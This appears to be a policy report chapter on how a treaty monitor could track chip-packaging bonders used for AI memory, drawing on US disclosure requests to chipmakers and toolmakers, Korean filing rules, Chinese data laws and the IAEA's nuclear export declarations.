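American officials have asked chip companies for the kind of records a treaty monitor would want. In 2021 the Commerce Department sent questions to the whole industry, and several of the largest chipmakers replied without naming their customers. In November 2024 a House committee wrote to five toolmakers about their sales to China and learned much more. Neither request was about bonders, but the replies give a fair idea of what companies in this industry will disclose and how much pressure it takes.

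### The Commerce Department's questionnaire, 2021

In 2021 a chip shortage was idling American car plants, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to know whether anyone was hoarding chips. Her team had spent months meeting companies, but many refused to hand over business data, according to the Taipei Times (2021). On 24 September her department published a questionnaire and gave companies 45 days to reply.

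The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) invited answers from American and foreign chip designers, manufacturers, equipment suppliers and buyers. For the products with the largest backlog of orders, it asked where the company made and packaged each one, who its three largest customers were and what share of sales each accounted for. A full answer from a memory maker would have shown a monitor where the company packaged its memory and for whom. Companies could file a confidential version alongside a public one, and the bureau promised to protect business secrets.

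Answering was voluntary, but *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reported that the administration was considering using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel answers. In October the department said the decision would depend on the number and quality of the replies (Reuters, *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request*, 2021). In the last two weeks Raimondo telephoned the heads of all the major chip producers, and she told Bloomberg that every one had promised to comply (*All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*).

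Kim, Kim and Jung's *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data* counts 189 submissions on the government's website by the deadline. The department later reported more than 150 responses. The counts may differ because some companies had filed more than one document. GM and BMW answered, while Hyundai and Kia reportedly decided not to after consulting the Korean government.

Companies guarded their customers' names most closely. Samsung left out customers and inventory levels, and marked everything it sent as confidential. SK hynix reported inventory by the industry that used the chips, such as computers, instead of by product. TSMC sent nothing that identified a customer. Lee and Yang (2021) found in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* that ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging contractor, had left most columns of its public form blank and attached a data sheet that outsiders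 could not open.

Samsung said that its contracts prevented it from naming customers and that it had consulted the Commerce Department first. The department therefore seems to have accepted the omission of names before it read the answers. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Korea's finance ministry had confirmed that companies had been negotiating with Washington over how much data to send.

The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) praised the quality of the answers but published very little detail. It gave medians, such as buyers' stocks of scarce chips, which fell from 40 days' supply to under five, and named the types of chip in shortest supply. The department was following up with companies that had not replied or had replied less fully than others. As far as is publicly known, it never used the Defense Production Act to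 force an answer.

Medians were good enough for studying a shortage, because they can show that buyers in general are running out of chips. But a monitor looking for an undeclared production line needs the figures for one plant, which a median doesn't reveal.

### The House committee and five toolmakers, 2024–2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates China's government and recommends policy to Congress. In November 2024 it wrote to Applied Materials, KLA and Lam in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In its *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024), the committee asked each firm for its revenue from several kinds of Chinese customer, its 30 largest customers in China, and the number of machines of each model it had shipped there each year since 2021. It also asked for a list of American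 licence applications, with the final user of each item.

Lam missed the 1 December deadline and an extension to 19 December. In a letter of 10 February, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) set a third date and threatened "compulsory process", which would normally mean a subpoena. The committee also publicly criticised the company that day in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025).

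All five firms eventually cooperated, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published in October 2025. The committee would have had trouble enforcing a subpoena against head offices in the Netherlands or Japan. But ASML and Tokyo Electron do business in the United States, and presumably did not want to be the only firms to refuse.

The firms supplied yearly revenue by type of customer, licence applications and the names of their largest Chinese customers. ASML's data also allowed the committee to count lithography machines by type. The answers were not fully comparable, because Applied Materials left out affiliates of the companies on American restricted lists, while the other firms included them, and one firm used calendar years instead of its fiscal years. The committee assumed all the figures were accurate. A monitor would need to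 settle its definitions before sending out the form, and would want a way to check the replies.

The questions did not cover serial numbers, plant addresses or repair visits. But officials could see which plants ASML wanted to support from its applications for American licences, which named its Chinese repair subsidiaries alongside two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn.

The committee published mostly combined totals, such as the $38 billion of goods and services that the five toolmakers sold to China in 2024, which was 39 percent of their revenue. It named five restricted companies that every toolmaker had among its top 30 Chinese customers, including YMTC and SMIC's Beijing company, but did not say how much each one bought. It also gave some figures for individual toolmakers. For example, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies already on an American restricted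 list, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. Most of the underlying documents remain on file with the committee, so outsiders cannot check them.

The committee got customers' names where the Commerce Department had not, but it wrote to five firms instead of a whole industry, so it could easily single out any that withheld information. It also asked about customers in a rival country, whom Congress had less reason to protect than the American and allied buyers in the 2021 survey.

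Toolmakers may be less open next time because the committee used their answers as evidence for restricting their own business. It recommended that the United States and its allies ban all equipment sales to the restricted companies and limit servicing at advanced plants.

### Why toolmakers keep secrets

A toolmaker usually signs a non-disclosure agreement before its engineers enter a customer's plant. The agreement typically covers what they learn there and may also cover the order itself. The contracts between toolmakers and memory makers are not public, but such agreements commonly let a company disclose what the law requires, often after warning the customer. That exception would have helped Samsung if it had been under a legal duty to report, but the 2021 questionnaire was voluntary.

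Bonding recipes are easier to protect than orders, because a monitor needs to know about the orders but not the recipes. Rivals would also like to know about orders, since an order for bonders that handle larger chips may reveal a memory maker's next product months before the machines arrive.

Even stock levels can be sensitive. Experts told KED Global that buyers can push for a lower price if they learn that a chipmaker has a full warehouse. One of Lee and Yang's sources thought memory makers had the most to lose from such leaks, because they sell one design for use in many devices.

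A toolmaker that reports could also lose orders to competitors that do not. In an invented example, two firms each sell a memory maker 50 bonders a year at $2 million apiece. If only one begins reporting and the customer moves ten of its yearly orders to the other, the reporting firm loses $20 million of sales a year. The risk is real, as DMG MORI's cancelled orders over relocation detectors show.

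### Hanmi's stock-exchange filings

Korean rules already require Hanmi to make some of its orders public. A company on KOSPI, Korea's main stock market, must announce any single supply contract worth at least 5 percent of its previous year's revenue. Hanmi's threshold for 2026 was about 28.8 billion won, according to 이. The June order from SK hynix came to 7.66 percent of revenue, as 권 reported, so Hanmi had to announce it. *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4* (Kang, 2026) also gives the delivery date and the name of the plant.

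| | SK hynix order, June 2026 | Taiwanese foundry order, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Named in the filing | Undisclosed |
| Value | 44.2 billion won | Undisclosed; thought to be just under 28.8 billion won |
| Machine | TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin | 2.5D packaging bonder |
| Number | About 15, estimated from a typical price | Reportedly ten or more |
| Delivery | By early September | Already under way |
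| Plant | M15X in Cheongju, according to industry watchers | Undisclosed |

If the reports about the Taiwanese order are right, the machines cost less than 2.9 billion won each. That is slightly below the typical price of an HBM bonder, so the threshold lets through more of the cheaper machines.

A customer could also order nine HBM bonders without a public announcement, because at 3 billion won each they would cost 27 billion won, which is below the disclosure threshold. At the illustrative rates used earlier, those nine could stack memory for 225,000 accelerators a year. The threshold rises with Hanmi's revenue, so if sales doubled, a customer could order 19 machines without public notice. Korean companies can also apply to withhold contract details temporarily on grounds of business secrecy.

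The June filing listed the buyer, model, value and date, and reporters quickly inferred most of the rest, connecting the order with SK hynix's plans to make more HBM4 for Nvidia. A customer would rather its rivals did not make that sort of inference. But SK hynix could not have avoided the announcement by choosing another KOSPI company of similar size, and it kept buying from Hanmi. This suggests that customers will tolerate some disclosure when the law requires it. A treaty could require a similar notice for orders of even a single machine, sent to the monitor instead of the public.

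### What Chinese law could punish

Reporting on a Chinese plant is riskier, especially for people and files inside China. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. Singapore Customs would probably count as such a body, but a treaty monitor might not. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

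Chinese police have had wider powers since 1 October 2026 to inspect how companies handle data, including transfers abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026). A Shanghai office that sent a monthly list of bonders to Singapore could therefore expect the police to ask about it.

The authorities could also treat the list as secret. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers economic and technological information whose release would harm national security. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is broader and covers even unclassified data that relate to national security and interests. A count of bonders at a plant that supplies the Chinese military could easily fall under either law, and the engineer who passed it on could go to prison.

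In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees on foreign pressure. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) concludes that they mostly organise and extend powers China has developed since 2020. Decree 834, on supply chains, matters most for a reporting scheme. Its Article 13 provides for action against anyone who unlawfully gathers supply-chain information in China, according to CISTEC, the Japanese trade-control body. It covers only unlawful gathering, so its reach depends on other laws, but Regfollower warns that officials have wide discretion over what counts as a violation. An engineer who counts machines during a repair and reports the total might be gathering such information.

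Article 15 of the same decree allows investigations of foreign firms that break off normal dealings with Chinese companies or discriminate against them. Penalties include trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). Rules issued in June let the commerce ministry question the parties and carry out investigations abroad, CISTEC reports. Article 15 applies much more clearly to denying supply than to monitoring, because a toolmaker that keeps serving its Chinese customers and reports on every country alike has neither broken off dealings nor obviously discriminated.

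The monitor could also become a target. Mok (2026), in *State Council, Provisions on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains*, notes that the decree covers international organisations as well as states if they take discriminatory measures or help undermine the security of China's supply chains.

Decree 835 covers foreign laws that reach into China. According to Baker McKenzie's *China Introduces New State Council Decrees on Supply Chain Security*, officials can declare such a law unjustified, forbid people in China to carry it out, and put foreign companies that help enforce it on a "malicious entities list". One test is whether the foreign state has a proper connection to the matter. Korea has a stronger connection to Hanmi than the United States does, so a Korean reporting duty should be easier to defend than an American one. China's commerce ministry is willing to use such powers.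 Fangda Partners reports that on 2 May the ministry issued its first formal blocking order against American measures, under older rules.

In October the ministry published draft regulations on trade secrets that would let it bar foreign violators from trade, investment and entry when they threaten China's national interests. Consultation was open until 24 November (Yin 2026, *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets*). A packaging plant could argue that its equipment list is a trade secret, and the ministry would decide whether reporting it threatened national interests.

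There is no public sign that China punished the five toolmakers for giving Congress the names of their Chinese customers. But the toolmakers gave those names before the 2026 decrees, and probably took them from records at their headquarters. Disclosing lists of repair visits compiled by staff in Wuhan would provoke China much more.

### Five possible remedies

If all suppliers had to report at once, a toolmaker would no longer lose business to rivals that don't report. The House committee made a similar argument about bans, saying that toolmakers in all allied countries should bear the short-term pain equally. Korea, Japan and Singapore could together cover nearly the whole market for HBM bonders if ASMPT complied. Chinese toolmakers would still be outside the scheme.

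Aggregated figures protect customers' plans only when enough companies contribute. The House report did not give KLA's 2024 sales to restricted Chinese companies, but a reader can estimate them. The report put Lam's at $3.7 billion. It also put such sales at 20 percent of the combined revenue of two American toolmakers, excluding Applied Materials, which leaves Lam and KLA. Their published revenues totaled about $24.7 billion, so their combined sales to restricted companies were about $4.9 billion, and KLA's share was roughly $1.2 billion.

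The market for HBM bonders is even more concentrated. If a monitor published the total number of bonders at SK hynix, ASMPT could subtract its own machines and learn roughly how many its Korean competitors had sold. The monitor should therefore collect individual records and publish only broad totals, such as one figure for all HBM bonders worldwide.

A recipient that kept records confidential would address the fear that they will reach competitors or hostile officials. Confidentiality alone may not be enough, because the Commerce Department offered it in 2021 and Samsung still withheld information about its customers. The House committee kept the documents it collected private but used them to argue for bans. Toolmakers would have more reason to trust a body that has no say over export licences and may use the records only to check compliance with the agreement. The International Atomic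 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already holds companies' confidential data under its own rules.

A Korean law could provide that a toolmaker which reports honestly to the monitor owes its customer no damages for breach of contract, which would remove Samsung's reason for withholding names. But only Beijing could grant immunity from Chinese law, and both the Data Security Law and Decree 835 allow it to approve disclosures in advance. Without its approval, the safest rule would be to request only records that the toolmaker already keeps outside China. That would protect local staff, but the monitor would have poorer information about machines that moved after delivery.

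Payment is the weakest of these remedies, except for small expenses such as clerks' time. A monitor could afford to compensate the firm in the earlier example, which would lose about $9 million in profit on ten bonders at Hanmi's 2024 margin. But the customer would still have moved its orders to a firm that does not report, so the monitor would pay more each year for records of fewer machines.

The House committee suggested instead paying rewards to insiders, including some in China, who report serious export violations. This might uncover a hidden production line that no company would admit to. But a Chinese engineer who reported one would risk an espionage charge, and a plant that suspected visiting engineers of earning rewards would have good reason to let fewer of them in.

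## Export declarations on the nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors already receive supplier records much like those that bonder monitoring would need. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, governments also send it regular reports on exports of reactor, enrichment and other nuclear equipment. Years of use have exposed the system's weak points, some of which would be worse in bonder monitoring.

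### What Iraq had bought

Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors mainly counted the nuclear material that a state had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's research site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

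*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern 2023) explains that Iraq had relied heavily on imported equipment and materials. Some of these imports were on the Trigger List, which names equipment that suppliers had agreed to export only if the IAEA could inspect its use. Others were dual-use goods. Exporting governments had to get assurances about inspections from the buyer's government, but they did not have to tell the IAEA about the sale.

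In February 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed that all states report their nuclear exports and that the agency verify the reports. The staff dropped verification from a second version in June, but the Board of Governors, the group of states that oversees the agency, still would not make reporting compulsory. It adopted a voluntary scheme instead in February 1993. Thirty-five states and the European Union eventually joined, though few were still sending reports by 2022, apparently because compulsory reporting had replaced the scheme.

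The voluntary scheme did have one lasting effect. Governments adopted its equipment list with little debate when they negotiated the Additional Protocol a few years later. Toolmakers' home states could prepare for an AI agreement in the same way, by agreeing on a list of packaging tools and reporting on them voluntarily.

### What the protocol requires

The IAEA's Board approved the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* in May 1997, and each state that joins concludes its own protocol based on it. Three of the duties in the model matter most for a comparison with bonders.

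| What the state reports | Required information | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and construction on a list of 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or reactor control rods | Scale of operations at each location | Within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, then by 15 May each year |
| Every export of listed equipment and materials | Identity, quantity, place of intended use, and actual or expected export date | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
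| Imports of those items, if the IAEA asks | Confirmation of what the exporting state reported | Within 60 days of the request |

The export list covers reactors and the materials used in them, such as heavy water and graphite. It also covers equipment for making fuel, enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water and converting uranium from one chemical form to another.

The model text leaves much of the detail to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which are advisory but widely followed. Under these guidelines, states should report serial numbers and the names and addresses of the manufacturer and the company that will use the item. In one worked example, an imaginary country reports the export of three lasers, each with its own serial number, to a named firm abroad. A state with no exports in a quarter should still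 send a form marked "Nothing to declare", so that the IAEA knows it did not forget to report.

An importing state that has not received an item should write "not received" on its reply. The IAEA's analysts use these replies to compare exports with imports, and also look for sales that appear in commercial trade data but not in a state's declaration. Goodman and Stern call the comparison a basic method that has helped find anomalies.

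If something does not match, the IAEA must normally let the state explain before asking to visit. It can then request access, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, to a declared factory or to a place where the importing state has confirmed an item went. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples and examine production and shipping records. The protocol forbids them to verify every declaration mechanically, so most entries never lead to a visit.

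Companies supply much of the raw information through their governments. In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules direct exporters to send reports on listed items to the Commerce Department. Korea, Japan and the European states would need comparable arrangements for bonders, though some can collect more information under their current laws than others.

### Purchases that never happened

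Export declarations leave out the buyers whom suppliers turned away. A state building a secret plant may approach several companies before one agrees to sell, and each company that refuses is left with an email or a request for a quotation.

The IAEA began collecting such enquiries after Libya's secret weapons programme came to light in December 2003. According to *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen 2009), the agency had picked up weak signs of the programme but had not understood their importance. Tarvainen headed the unit that the IAEA set up in November 2004 to study nuclear procurement networks. In 2006 the unit launched an outreach programme inviting governments to pass on enquiries their companies had received but not fulfilled, and export licences the governments had refused.

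By the end of 2007 the IAEA had contacted some 20 states, and several were already sending information. Its staff had also proposed that the Board ask every member state for such data, but the committee considering this could not agree on any recommendations. The programme therefore continued through voluntary arrangements with individual governments. A 2014 abstract by Marinova, an IAEA analyst, again refers to "several" participating states, which give the IAEA the original details of enquiries received by specialist suppliers.

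Member states reported 130 unfulfilled enquiries in 2018 and 160 in 2019, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). That is about three a week worldwide, few enough for analysts to read each one. The report does not give the number that led to a discovery.

A similar channel for bonders would need a narrower definition of a suspicious enquiry, because a legitimate plant that asks four toolmakers for quotations and buys from one leaves the other three with enquiries that led to no sale. A monitor would learn more from unusual requests, such as one from a buyer who will not name the plant. The most informative would be an order for spare parts from a buyer the toolmaker has never supplied with a machine, because that buyer probably has a second-hand bonder or one that is missing from the register.

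Companies will also want to know who can read what they send. Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency's rules for this must cover how staff handle confidential information, staff conditions of employment and what happens after a breach. The Board approves the rules and reviews them periodically. Tarvainen says the agency handles outreach information with high confidentiality, as agreed with each participating state.

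These protections are stronger than a promise from an export-control office, but they are not perfect. The 2019 implementation report is marked restricted, yet anyone can read it on a public blog. It covers states rather than individual companies, so the leak exposed no customer lists. A toolmaker worried about keeping its orders from SK hynix confidential would probably still mention the leak.

### How well the system has worked

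No export declaration under the protocol is publicly known to have exposed a secret nuclear plant on its own. Goodman and Stern write that the IAEA has sometimes used trade and procurement data to work out when an activity started or stopped, and that some of these timelines contradicted what it had been told. They do not name the countries. The IAEA keeps its evaluations of individual states confidential, so there may be successes that are not public.

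The Libyan case shows that procurement data is valuable but hard to get in time. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. The parts had been made in Malaysia for a smuggling network, and intelligence agencies, not the IAEA, had tracked them. An honest export declaration would have been very useful, but the network existed to avoid such declarations.

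A broader duty to declare can reveal activities that do not appear in trade records. In August 2004, while preparing its first declarations under its protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. The experiment had not depended on a suspicious import, but the government had to describe its nuclear research, which gave it a reason to ask its laboratories what they had been doing.

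Many states report late or not at all. In 2019 the IAEA received declarations from 113 states, about 80 percent of those with a protocol in force. Another 23 sent nothing that year, and 16 of these had never sent their first declaration. Eighteen states were significantly late, ten of them repeatedly.

Of the 23 states that did not report, 21 had little or no nuclear activity, so these figures are less bad than they look. The countries that make bonders have capable customs services and only a few toolmakers each, so they should find reporting easier. But five of the late states had at least one facility under IAEA inspection, which suggests that states with something to report can still be late.

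The quality of declarations is a more serious concern. In 20 states with inspected facilities, the national authority had limited ability to check what operators told it before passing the information to the IAEA. A trade ministry that simply forwarded Hanmi's spreadsheet would have the same problem, so the ministry should at least compare the spreadsheet with customs records first.

The protocol was in force in 144 states in June 2025 and not in force in 47 others that had inspection agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have since joined, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. A supplier state that has joined must still tell the IAEA about its sales to a state that hasn't, which gives the agency some information about places where it has few other sources.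 But the protocol doesn't require the buyer's government to confirm the delivery.

Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It twice applied the terms voluntarily and then stopped, most recently in February 2021. According to IAEA (2026), the Board found in June 2025 that Iran had not complied with its basic inspection agreement because it failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. Other states' export reports could not make up for the lost access. Suppliers' records will probably also become less useful to a bonder monitor once the host state stops cooperating.

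### An illustrative declaration for packaging tools

The form below adapts the IAEA's export form to a TC bonder. It is an illustration with invented data, and no treaty draft contains it. The nuclear form records where the buyer intends to use the item but nothing later, so the main additions are fields for what happens after delivery.

| Field | Example entry | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool type | TC bonder for HBM, two bond heads | Exporting state, every quarter |
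| Serial number | TB-0417 | Exporting state, every quarter |
| Buyer | Memory maker M, with company address | Exporting state, every quarter |
| Site | Plant 2, Building C, with street address and coordinates | Exporting state, every quarter |
| Export date | 9 February 2027 | Exporting state, every quarter |
| Installation | Engineers accepted the machine on site on 2 April 2027 | Toolmaker's home state, every quarter |
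| Major parts | One bond-head assembly and six heaters, sent on 20 August 2027 | Toolmaker's home state, every year |
| Service visits | 21 August 2027; engineer saw the serial plate | Toolmaker's home state, every year |
| Resale, move or scrapping | None reported | Owner's state, within 30 days of the event |

The exporting state and the toolmaker's home state may differ. A Besi machine built in Malaysia would appear in Malaysia's export report, while the Netherlands or Singapore might have the records of its later repairs. The monitor would match the two by serial number. If Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, the Netherlands would also have to report the sale.

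The form leaves out prices, bonding recipes and finished output, which would answer some of the commercial objections. It could include a reading from the bonder's signed counter, if it had one, but a scheme could start without these readings.

If a state's annual update does not mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes that the entry is still correct. That is sensible for a building but would be risky for bonders, because someone could move a bonder off site the day after an engineer's visit. The monitor should mark an unmentioned bonder's location as unconfirmed since the last visit.

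### Fifteen bonders declared, twelve confirmed

Suppose a state declares that it exported 15 bonders to one country between January and March 2027. The protocol requires this declaration by 30 May. On 1 June, the monitor asks the importing state to confirm the shipments. The reply is due by 31 July, and it confirms only 12 bonders.

The monitor would start with the serial numbers, which identify the three missing machines and show whether they had the same buyer. Without serial numbers, it would know only that the totals differed. Without them it could also miss a substitution, in which the importer confirms 15 machines but three are older ones it already owned.

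| Possible explanation | Innocent or suspicious | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter reported an expected date and the shipment slipped | Innocent | Customs record; machines still at the factory |
| The machines are in a bonded warehouse at the port | Innocent | Warehouse receipt and a check of the serial plates |
| The buyer rejected them and sent them back | Innocent | Return shipment and the toolmaker's repair file |
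| The importer thinks that this model is not on the list | Innocent | Technical specification |
| Someone copied three serial numbers wrongly | Innocent | Photographs of the plates |
| The buyer sent them on to its plant in another country | Innocent if that plant has declared them | Re-export record and the other state's confirmation |
| The importing state put them on an undeclared line | Suspicious | Installation record, service visits and parts orders |
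| The buyer hid them from its own government | Suspicious | Delivery records and an inspection of the buyer's sites |
| A dealer diverted them to a third country | Suspicious | Freight and insurance documents |
| The exporter gave a false destination to hide a different sale | Suspicious | Payment records and the exporter's own customs data |

So the mismatch alone doesn't show which state is wrong, or whether either has cheated. The most useful record to check next would usually be the installation entry. New bonders nearly always need the toolmaker's engineers to install them, and if those engineers had set up the three machines at an address in the importing state, that state would find it very hard to explain a reply of "not received".

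If the three machines began work at the start of March, they would have run for five months by the end of July. At the illustrative rates used earlier, they could have stacked enough memory for about 31,000 accelerators before the monitor received the importer's answer. Bonder exports are few enough for states to report them monthly and confirm them within two weeks, which would shorten the delay considerably.

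A government that cheated carefully would confirm all 15 tools at a declared plant, rather than 12, and run three of them elsewhere, so that the paperwork matched. Inspectors who checked five of the 15 at random would have a 74 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Matching declarations is therefore best at catching errors, dishonest companies and diversion in transit. It is much weaker against a government that is prepared to lie consistently, unless the monitor can send someone to look.

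### Where bonders differ from nuclear equipment

The nuclear export list mostly contains items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. A rotor tube for a uranium centrifuge has few other buyers, so a sale is informative even if the customer is unknown. Many TC bonders, by contrast, go to plants that make products other than HBM, so a sale alone is less informative. The protocol's negotiators faced a similar difficulty with beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which have both nuclear and other uses. They left the facilities that produce these materials off the manufacturing list (Mayhew 2023, *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*).

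Graphite is the closest nuclear precedent for a bonder, because industry uses very pure graphite for many purposes besides reactors. The protocol covers exports of more than 30 tonnes to one country in a year and lets the exporting government decide whether the graphite is for reactor use. Neither rule would work for bonders, because even one unreported bonder would matter, and a plant could switch a machine from ordinary memory to HBM after the government had decided not to report it. States should report every capable bonder and leave the question of its use to the monitor. This need not burden trade much, because a reporting list does not restrict any sale, as Mayhew points out about the nuclear lists.

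Packaging technology also changes faster than the nuclear fuel cycle, and the protocol's lists have not kept up even with the fuel cycle. The Board can amend them on the advice of a working group of experts, and a change takes effect four months later without every state having to ratify it. But nobody had formally proposed an amendment by 2023, while the group of supplier states that maintains the Trigger List had repeatedly revised its own version.

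Mayhew describes a study that examined 38 technologies and presented 12 of them as cases for reviewing the lists, including special valves for centrifuge plants. The entry for reactor coolant pumps still refers to an industry standard that has changed, so a state might report too many pumps or too few. Some items, such as nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain, may no longer belong on the lists.

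A bonder list that went 26 years without an update would be useless. HBM is only about half that old, and hybrid bonding may replace TC bonding for some stacks within a few years. The list should therefore describe what a machine does, such as joining memory chips into a stack, instead of naming its method or model. It should also be reviewed automatically every year, because the nuclear experience suggests that a simple procedure becomes politically difficult if states never use it. Goodman and Stern suggest updating the old voluntary scheme's list first. New bonding machines could similarly start on a voluntary list while experts debate the binding one.

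Resale within a country creates a different gap. If a plant sells a used bonder abroad, its country should report a new export, but a sale to a firm in the next town requires no export declaration. If 5 percent of registered bonders changed address each year without a report, about 23 percent would no longer be where the register placed them after five years. Owners would therefore have to report such moves themselves, and monitors could check those reports against service visits and parts orders.

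The protocol's rules on access would also suit bonders poorly. If the importing state denies receiving a machine, inspectors have no confirmed place of use to visit. The IAEA can still name a suspect location, but it must first take environmental samples there, and it may look around only if the results do not resolve the question. Sampling first makes sense for uranium enrichment, which can leave telltale particles on walls and soil, but a TC bonder leaves nothing so distinctive outside the building. An AI agreement would have to let inspectors go straight in and read the serial plates.

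Domestic supply is the largest gap. A bonder that a Chinese toolmaker sells to a Chinese memory plant would appear in no export report. The protocol deals with this problem through its manufacturing declarations, so a packaging agreement would need them as well. Let $I_0$ be the number of bonders in a state at the start of the year, $D$ the number it makes, $M$ its imports, $X$ its exports and $S$ the number it scraps. At the end of the year it should have

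$$I_1 = I_0 + D + M - X - S$$

bonders, including any in warehouses. A state that starts with 200, makes 60, imports 40, exports 20 and scraps 10 should have 270. Other countries' export reports can confirm the 40 imports, and their replies to the monitor can confirm the 20 exports. Nobody abroad can confirm the 60, which at the same illustrative rates could stack memory for 1.5 million accelerators a year.

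Even a complete manufacturing declaration would come from the state under inspection. Under the IAEA's guidelines, states are asked to declare a factory's approximate capacity and use, or its production, but not factories that could make a listed item and are not doing so. A similar rule for bonders would leave out a machine-tool plant that could switch to making them within months. Foreign suppliers of heaters, cameras and precision stages might notice the switch from their orders, at least until the state could make those parts too. After that, the monitor would need inspectors in the toolmaker's factory to count bonders as they left the assembly hall.
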